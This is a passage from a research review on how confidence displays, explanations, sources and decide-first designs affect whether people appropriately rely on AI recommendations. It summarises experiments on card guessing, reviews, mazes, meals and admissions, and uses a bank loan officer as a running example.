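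*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) made that comparison in an experiment with 703 people. Participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's stated chance that the card was red, and could then change their guess. In one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that people's confidence would clash with the AI's. For example, when the AI understated the chance of red, people saw too few red cards. In a second group, they skewed the cards the opposite way, and in a third, they didn't skew them. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three groups.

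When people's first guess was the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the more likely one. But the groups had also seen different cards, so alignment was not the only difference between them.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its participants saw cards skewed in the same way as the misaligned group's, but with AI scores that the researchers had adjusted using data from 302 other people. The adjustment reduced the largest misalignment by almost half, yet people chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often than the misaligned group. The researchers expect finer adjustments or more data to have a larger effect. Multicalibration has strong theoretical support, but so far it has shown only a small benefit for people's decisions.

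### Confidence in words and highlights

Language models usually answer in prose without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the wording how reliable an answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the two. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

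With the models' default explanations, people tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, although people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models'. These results concern how likely people thought the answers were to be right, and judging this better does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

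The phrasing of a hedge may also matter. The tianpan.co blog post *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people agree less often with wrong answers and decide more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had no significant effect. The post concludes that users respond more to a model that "owns its uncertainty". That is plausible, but a significant result for one phrasing and a non-significant result for the other don't prove that their effects differ.

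Visual cues can show which part of an answer is uncertain, but they can also change how people check it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared cues attached to individual words, to relations within the answer, and to the answer as a whole. Cues on individual words made people agree with the model more. Cues on relations or on the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers, and cues on relations also led them to check fewer outside sources. People may treat such cues as a substitute for checking, even when a designer adds them to encourage it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), highlighting uncertain words was the least effective of three interventions and worsened people's impressions of the system.

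Researchers are now studying visual cues in a wider range of decisions. *More Is Not Better* (Ojewale et al., 2026), cited in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026), examines uncertainty cues from language models in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. Benk and Sokol object that calibration requires knowing which answers are correct, which is often impossible for such decisions.

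### When to show confidence, and in what form

Before adding a confidence score, a designer can check whether it could improve decisions. The bank could group old applications by the model's confidence and compare the model's accuracy with the officers' unaided accuracy in each group. Suppose officers are more accurate on low-confidence applications (72% against the model's 60%), and the model is more accurate on high-confidence ones (95% against 85%). A score would then help officers decide when to use their own judgement. If the model is more accurate in every group, as in the income experiment, a low score alone is no reason to override it. Officers would need other information to do better than the model.

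If the check is encouraging, a short frequency statement such as "right on about 7 in 10 applications like this one" is a reasonable first version to test. People adjusted their reliance to frequencies in both experiments that used them, but percentages had no detectable effect in the skin-cancer experiment. The statement will be false unless the figures are first calibrated, ideally on recent applications from the same bank.

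The test should include cases in which the model is confidently wrong. A display that makes officers follow high-confidence advice more often will probably raise their RAIR, but may lower their RSR on these cases. If so, the designer has to decide whether the extra correct recommendations officers accept outweigh the right answers they give up. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour can do far more harm than an unnecessary appointment, the designer can't decide this just by counting right answers.

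When a system answers in prose, its wording should vary with the model's confidence. A chatbot that hedges every answer equally doesn't help people choose which answers to check. Designers should also avoid needlessly long explanations, since people may mistake length for reliability.

The best display may be different if people will later have to decide without the AI. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised making probability judgements with an AI that was about 94% accurate, then took a test without it. The researchers displayed the same AI's predictions in three ways, and the display best calibrated to the AI was not necessarily the best for learning. A bank that uses its loan model to train new officers should therefore also test how well the officers judge applications without the model.

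## Do explanations and sources help people catch a wrong recommendation?

A loan officer can't tell from a confidence score which of the model's confident recommendations are wrong. An explanation might help her, because it concerns the application in front of her. If the explanation shows that the model recommended refusal because of a debt the applicant has already repaid, she can notice the mistake and approve the loan.

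Explanations come in several kinds. *Feature-based explanations* show which parts of the input most influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words in a review. *Example-based explanations* show similar past cases and their outcomes. *Free-text explanations*, such as those written by language models, give reasons in ordinary sentences. An interface can also show sources, such as links or passages from documents, so people can check an answer themselves.

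Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful.

### Explanations make bad advice more convincing too

In early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when the AI explained its recommendations, but the explanations may not have helped them catch wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, who would have improved just by agreeing with it more often. In one experiment on detecting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%.

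Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's in their own experiment, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. They recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

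Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For law questions, it was a short written argument.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw its highlighting. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

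People agreed with wrong advice more often, probably because an explanation is an argument for one answer. In one book review, the AI highlighted an enthusiastic opening, and a reader could easily have stopped there and missed the negative ending. Poor highlighting by the AI can't be the whole problem, because highlighting phrases the researcher chose didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

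Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its highlighting did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was less confident than usual. The 25 reviews where the AI was least confident included seven of its eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on the other 18, so people had to work out which recommendations to reject, as well as doubt the AI more.

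Two later experiments also failed to show that explanations help people reject wrong advice. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, while RSR fell from 72% to 69%, not a significant change. Each RSR figure has a standard error of about three points, so the true fall could plausibly be as large as the rise in RAIR. The researchers' conclusion that highlighting did not simply make people rely on the AI more may therefore be too favourable.

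In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without free-text explanations and 38% of the time with them. Appropriate reliance still rose by two to four percentage points with explanations, because people followed more of the correct advice. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

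### An explanation helps if people can use it to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI says that a path exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is quick, even though finding one may take a long time. If the line does cross a wall, however, the AI's claim could still be true, because another path may exist.

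For a loan application, an explanation that the officer can't use to check the recommendation might look like this:

> Refuse. Main factors: existing debt, length of employment, income.

An explanation that she can check might look like this:

> I recommend refusing the application. Debt payments are $1,450 a month, which is 45% of income, and the bank's limit is 40%. The payments are $900 for the mortgage (bank statement, page 2) and $550 for the car loan (credit report, page 1).

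The officer will probably agree that debt, employment and income matter, but they matter whether the recommendation is right or wrong. With the second explanation, she can open the credit report and see that the applicant finished paying for the car last month. Payments on the applicant's other debts are 28% of income, so the stated reason for refusal no longer applies.

Even then, the officer has checked only the reason, not the prediction, because nobody can look up whether the applicant will repay. If the applicant has another weakness that justifies refusal, the model was right for the wrong reason, and she might wrongly override it. The recommendation could also be wrong even if every figure is correct, for example because the model ignored the applicant's large savings. Fok and Weld consider such plausible but mistaken reasoning common, and think it explains why explanations so rarely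 expose errors.

The same type of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check that label.

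To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Could people use the explanation to check the answer? | Did people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but it is not a strong test, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations as checkable or not after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in many other ways. At least one of the five successes is doubtful. A 2020 paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed what seems to be the same quiz experiment as a case where people with the AI did not beat the AI alone.

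Example-based explanations are also hard to fit into this account. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied meal planning) that compared highlighting with examples on two tasks, one of which was predicting people's incomes. Only examples improved overall performance, even though nobody can verify a person's income by looking at two similar people. Perhaps the examples gave participants useful information about the task. However, Schemmer and colleagues list a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples had no effect on appropriate reliance.

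Fok and Weld's claim is more convincing for complementary performance than for improvement in general. People can become more accurate without verifying anything, for instance by learning from examples. But to beat an AI that is usually right, they have to identify its mistakes, and it is hard to see how an explanation could help them do that unless they can check something in it.

### Checking also has to be worth the effort

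Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, not necessarily a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. People accept the recommendation when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

Suppose the loan model is wrong on one application in 20, and the officer notices every error when she rechecks a file. If each check takes ten minutes, she finds one error every 200 minutes. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, she finds one every 20 minutes. The explanation might well lead her to check files she would otherwise sensibly skip.

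According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations partly because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the fat or calorie content of a meal from a photograph gains little from a list of the ingredients and their values, because adding up the values is as much work as making the estimate.

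Five studies with 731 people tested this account. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, which was close to people's own accuracy. In the explanation conditions, it also showed its path to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The results mostly fit the account:

- **Difficulty.** Without explanations, people overrelied more as the mazes became harder. A highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones, where checking the path saved the most work.
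- **Form.** Some people saw the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right…") instead of a line on the maze. They overrelied about as much as people who saw no explanation.
- **Reward.** People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
- **Obvious errors.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero. But only 15 people saw this version, each with three wrong recommendations.

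The list of directions shows why an explanation that people can check in principle isn't always enough. It contained the same information as the highlighted path, but comparing it with the maze was tedious. Fok and Weld also say that an explanation has to reduce the effort of checking, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The larger bonus reduced overreliance without changing what people could verify, which is a reason to prefer the cost-benefit account. But a larger reward wouldn't help an officer who sees only "existing debt, length of employment, income", because she can't tell from those factors whether the recommendation is right, however long she studies them.

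Mazes are also an unusually favourable test of explanations. Every wrong recommendation came with a visible mistake, whereas a real model can give a flawless-looking argument for a wrong answer. Software also has to detect that the path has crossed a wall before it can colour the path blue, and software that can do that could reject the path and look for another exit.

### Language models: explanations, sources and evidence

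Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched people think aloud as they used a model's answers, then ran a large controlled experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they noticed an inconsistency in the explanation, such as two contradictory statements.

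Unlike explanations, clickable sources led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Yet people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the credibility of the linked sources may have influenced people more than the contents did. The researchers had also made sure that the sources contained correct information. In practice, if a lawyer's tool cites an invented case and she doesn't look it up, the citation may only make her more confident in a false answer.

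Warren and colleagues tried to make evidence easier to consult by letting people open two evidence documents without leaving the interface. They asked 208 participants to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as its construction used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no real explanation.

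Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants most often named the evidence as a basis for their decision. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

| | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
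| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the AI's verdicts were not significant. But people with either kind of explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, so an explanation may partly replace the checking that designers hope it will encourage. Opening less of the evidence did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations summarised the documents and people still consulted the evidence when an explanation seemed flawed.

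The experiment doesn't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could reject a wrong verdict without finding the right answer. The researchers introduced this choice after a pilot in which people read the evidence and ignored the AI. Ignoring the AI could be sensible in a real fact-checking office, but it would save no time.

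*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared sources and explanations more directly by having people check an AI's answers against a PDF document. Some also saw passages the system had retrieved from the document, and others saw an explanation by a language model. Both additions made checking faster without reducing accuracy. People accepted more of the AI's answers when they saw the explanation than when they had only the PDF, and fewer when they saw the passages. People who have to interpret a passage themselves may stay more involved than those who read a finished argument.

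Sources may also help people judge claims about data. In two experiments reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations made a chatbot's correct claims seem more accurate and its incorrect claims seem less accurate than they did without explanations. People also judged the incorrect claims better with citations than with the chatbot's computer code. The experiments measured judgements of accuracy rather than decisions, but citations improved those judgements for both correct and incorrect claims, which explanations alone have rarely done.

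Sources may have an advantage because they give people information that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. A model that misremembers a fact will probably repeat the mistake when it justifies its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a model's justifications help people tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The paper concludes that making justifications more useful for this requires outside information suited to the subject. For the loan officer, that could be the credit report itself.

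### Explanations that cite the question

Sometimes the question already contains the material people need. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. When their first answer was wrong, teams gave it up 12% more often if an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

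In one round, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with a team's first answer, while another AI with 80% confidence disagreed. The players read both explanations and found the second AI's citation more trustworthy because it referred to the text of the question. They switched to its answer, which was correct, whereas following the more confident AI would have left them with the wrong one.

These results are observational, since the tournament did not randomly assign explanations to questions. An AI may cite clues more precisely when the question is easier or when it knows the answer, so the citations may not have caused all of the better switching. Explanations also played a small part in the players' discussions. When teams revised an answer with the AIs' help, they relied on explanations in only about 4% of decisions. They most often followed an answer on which the AIs agreed (55%) or used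 their own knowledge (35%).

Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that accompanied correct answers with the features that persuaded players. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI was right, but players were drawn to explanations that contained quotes. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked highly both as a sign of a correct answer and in persuading players.

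A designer who adds quotes to every explanation may therefore make all the explanations more persuasive, including the wrong ones. It would be safer if the software confirmed that each quote appears in the source and let people open the passage with one click. The software can't confirm that a quote supports the conclusion, so a test of the interface should include wrong recommendations with genuine but irrelevant quotes. If RSR falls on those cases, people are treating the presence of a quote as proof instead of reading it.

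## Should people decide before they see the AI's recommendation?

Explanations and sources help the loan officer only if she reads them critically, and a recommendation at the top of the screen may discourage her from doing so. Once she has seen a recommendation to refuse the loan, she may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. Some designers have therefore changed when people see the recommendation, or withheld it altogether.

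*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to what we learn or decide first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. But deciding first can also anchor people to their own answer, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected had happened in the hotel-review experiment.

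Officers who decide first can also see where they disagree with the model and review those cases. In the imaginary loan test, the officers and the model agreed on 66 of 100 applications, so officers who decided first would know to review the other 34. But on 8 of the 66, both had made the same mistake. Seeing the model agree could make officers more confident in those wrong answers, as it did in the skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues.

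### Deciding first, waiting and asking for advice

Doctors interrupt their own quick judgements with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues applied this approach, called cognitive forcing, to AI-assisted decisions because they suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation. People seem instead to form a general impression of the AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the AI.

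Their experiment included 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate. Each participant used one or two of these six designs:

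- **No AI.** People saw only the picture and the lists.
- **Explanation.** People immediately saw the AI's suggestions, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each replacement.
- **Uncertainty.** This was the same, but the AI also stated its confidence when it was unsure.
- **On demand.** People saw the suggestions and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Decide first.** People answered alone, then saw the suggestions and explanation and could change their answer.
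- **Wait.** People saw the suggestions and explanation after 30 seconds.

The researchers compared the last three, the forcing designs, with the two that showed suggestions immediately. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestions | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
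| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so the AI's mistakes still greatly harmed people's decisions, even with forcing. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

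Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those meals would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points on its own. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which suggests people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting for advice or asking for it.

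### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. If so, designers face a trade-off, because people may avoid a system that would help them catch errors.

The direct comparison only modestly supports this conclusion. On a five-point scale, people on average trusted the system slightly less with forcing than without it (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less willing to use it frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but rated the task as about equally difficult.

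The researchers also found that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. That fits a trade-off, but a simpler explanation is that people who notice the AI has made several mistakes have a good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface looks like.

The effects may also depend on *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. The researchers split participants into high and low groups on this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the high group's rate of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%. The low group's rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Yet the high group trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate suggestions, while the low group's ratings did not differ significantly.

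Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. But when the AI was wrong, the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points). The researchers suggest that people who don't enjoy thinking hard might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

### Less reliance or better reliance?

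A design that makes people reject more bad advice may also make them reject more good advice.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson checked for this with 400 people, who answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was wrong on the logic questions. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw one of three changes:

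- **Disclaimer.** A sentence reminded people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting.** Colour marked the words about which the model was uncertain.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The table shows how people used the advice on logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
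|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The first column is RAIR. The second is 100% minus RSR, except that it also includes cases where both the person and the AI were wrong. A ratio of 1 means that people followed correct and wrong advice equally often.

The results for highlighting show why the second column isn't enough. With highlighting, people followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often, but they also followed correct advice 14 points less often. Neither the drop in following correct advice nor the improvement in the ratio was statistically significant. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly.

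With the jars, none of the changes did. The implicit answer reduced the share of people who moved at all towards useful advice from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. People relied on the AI less but were hardly better at choosing when to rely on it. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

The disclaimer's success probably doesn't justify adding a warning to every product. It was one significant result among many comparisons, and each person answered only two logic questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo and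 colleagues themselves expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes.

Results in this field are often mixed. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions of various kinds improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### An explanation without a recommendation

People may think harder about the AI's information if they have to work out the answer themselves. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this by measuring whether people learned from the AI's help.

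Participants said which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact was relevant to three questions, one before the AI's help, one with it and one afterwards. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first and last question. Someone who went from 60% to 80% correct would score 0.5. Three experiments compared different kinds of help with simply telling people whether their answers were right.

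| Kind of help | Participants | Learning with the AI | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Decide first, then see both | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation on its own led to significantly more learning than the feedback. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. A typical explanation was "Avocados are a significant source of fat", so people had to find the avocado and draw the conclusion themselves. People with a high need for cognition learned more from these explanations than others (0.39 against 0.26).

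The researchers had also expected people to learn from deciding first. They suggest that deciding first may make people reflect on what they already know, and so trust their own judgement more, without making them study the AI's reasons. This would also fit Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment, in which predicting first did not help people choose the right cases.

Explanations without recommendations may be useful for training new loan officers, but this experiment can't show that they help people catch errors, because the AI was always right. An officer who reasons from a false figure could reach the wrong decision just as easily as one who accepts a wrong recommendation. Withholding the recommendation also makes little difference if the explanation reveals it. An officer who reads that an applicant's debt payments are 45% of income, and that the bank's limit is 40%,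 can tell that the model would recommend rejecting the application.

A compromise is to show the recommendation with only part of the explanation, so that people have to complete the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance.

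### Arguments for and against each option

Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the system helps people generate and test possible answers but leaves the decision to them. If a loan officer is considering approval, the system might show her the evidence for and against it, then the evidence for and against refusal. Because the system doesn't recommend either option, she can't accept a recommendation without thinking.

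*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-classification experiment that compared ordinary recommendations with two alternatives. In one, the AI listed the evidence for and against each possible answer. In the other, it argued against the answer the person preferred. Each approach had advantages and disadvantages, so the experiment doesn't support replacing recommendations in general.

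Withholding the verdict can lead to more mistakes when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the loan test, the model was right on 22 of the 34 disagreements. Officers who saw only a list of arguments might well get many of those 22 wrong. Giving both sides equal space can also make a clear case look doubtful.

Reicherts and colleagues instead had the AI comment on people's own reasoning. Twenty-one people adjusted an investment portfolio with two assistants. One recommended funds, while the other asked people to write down their reasons and then commented on them. The commenting assistant helped people reflect and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending assistant gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. The sample was small, but the split suggests that some users will welcome an assistant that makes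 them write and others will find it tiresome.

### Discussing the disagreement with the AI

A loan officer often disagrees with only part of the model's reasoning. She may agree with how it assesses the applicant's income but think it gives too much weight to a late payment from years ago. An ordinary interface only lets her accept or reject the whole recommendation.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that lets people discuss such differences. Participants predicted whether applicants would be admitted to a graduate programme. They first stated how much each attribute, such as grades, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then showed its own estimates, and participants could discuss any attribute with it in a chat. A language model conducted the conversation, but its evidence came from a separate prediction model and that model's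 training data. The AI could also revise its estimates, moving further towards the participant's view when the participant's argument was stronger and its own prediction was less certain.

The researchers compared 48 people who used this system with 51 who answered first, then saw an ordinary recommendation and how much each attribute contributed to it. Another 54 worked alone. Each person judged four applicants, whom the researchers chose because they were hard for both people and the AI.

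| | Ordinary recommendation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong final decision when the AI was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong final decision when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |

Discussion significantly improved accuracy and reduced overreliance, while underreliance rose slightly but not significantly. Both groups had answered first, so deciding first can't explain the difference. However, people who used the discussion system were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone.

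The benefit also depends on the AI's accuracy, which was only about 50% on these applicants. If people made errors at the same rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would get about 65% of decisions right with discussion and 64% with ordinary recommendations. With a 90%-accurate AI, ordinary recommendations would be slightly better. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, but the calculation shows why a result from hard cases may not apply to a whole caseload. Ma and colleagues say that discussion may be unnecessary when either the person or the AI is already very good at the task.

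Conversation may even increase overreliance. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports that conversational explanations can create an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand the system better than they do. An officer who has received fluent answers to five questions may feel that she has checked the model's recommendation when she has only heard more of its reasoning.

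### A second opinion

A second AI can help the officer see which recommendations need attention if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 applications and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 68 applications and be right on 64 of those, or 94%. Each will be right on only half of the other 32, so the officer should concentrate on those.

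If the two models make identical errors, they will agree on all 100 applications, and she will learn nothing from their agreement. Two models trained on the same bank's records may well make nearly identical errors. She may still find the agreement persuasive, as people did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

A second opinion could also be designed to always disagree. Reicherts and colleagues describe work by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model acted as a devil's advocate in group decisions, arguing against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's view. This at least makes people consider an alternative. But the objection appears whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so its presence is not evidence of an error. People have to judge the argument itself, and a language model can argue plausibly against a correct recommendation too.

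### Breaking the task into steps

The designs described so far ask people to judge a complete recommendation. A model can instead show its work in stages, so that people can check and correct each one. For a loan application, it might list the applicant's debts, add up the monthly payments, compare them with income, and only then recommend a decision. An officer who knows that the applicant has repaid a listed car loan can remove it before the mistake affects the later stages.

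Suppose each of the four steps is right 95% of the time, errors are unrelated, and any error makes the recommendation wrong. The recommendation will then be right about 81% of the time. An officer who sees only the recommendation knows that about one in five is wrong, but not where to look for the error. If she can also see the steps, she can check each one against the file.

The dissertation by He examines a multi-step workflow of this kind for fact-checking and analyses people's reliance within the workflow as well as on the final advice. This matters because someone can accept a false intermediate result and then reason correctly from it. Measuring only the final decision would show that they overrelied, but not that they needed help with the intermediate step rather than the last one.

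Steps also give people more to check. If the officer approves the first three without reading them, she has done extra work without catching any errors, and having approved them may make her more confident in the result. The approach suits tasks whose steps have answers that people can look up, such as totals and dates. It helps less when the hard part is a single judgement, such as whether a new business will survive.

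### When is the extra effort worthwhile?

People generally prefer to avoid mental effort. David and colleagues found this across a wide range of tasks and people when they analysed more than 100 studies, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Forcing people to think therefore has a drawback even when it works.

Delaying the AI's recommendation can also take a lot of time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 applications adds 50 minutes. If the model is right on 80 of them, people spend 40 of those minutes waiting for correct recommendations. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people given an implicit answer about the jars spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice, relative to the time they took on their first answer. The disclaimer added little time. Spending more time did not reliably lead to more appropriate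 reliance.

Asking officers to decide first makes the most sense when they often know something the model doesn't and a wrong recommendation could do serious harm. The bank should not expect this step to improve accuracy by itself. If the model is much more accurate than the officers, the step may make decisions worse by encouraging officers to keep their own wrong answers.

A bank can test this by comparing a version where officers decide first with one that shows the recommendation immediately. It should measure the time each decision takes and the final accuracy, separately for correct and wrong recommendations. If deciding first leads officers to catch more errors but also to reject as many additional correct recommendations, the bank might require it only on applications where officers are likely to be more accurate than the model. To do that, the bank must be able to estimate how likely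 the officer and the model each are to be right.

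## Can the interface estimate who is more likely to be right, and adapt to it?

A bank that wants officers to decide first only where they are likely to beat the model has to compare the model's calibrated confidence with the officer's probability of being right on each application. The officer's probability is harder to estimate, and asking officers how confident they feel is unreliable. In *Who Should I Trust*, an early and unusually complete attempt at this comparison, Ma and colleagues instead estimated people's probability of being right from their earlier decisions.

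### Estimating how likely a person is to be right

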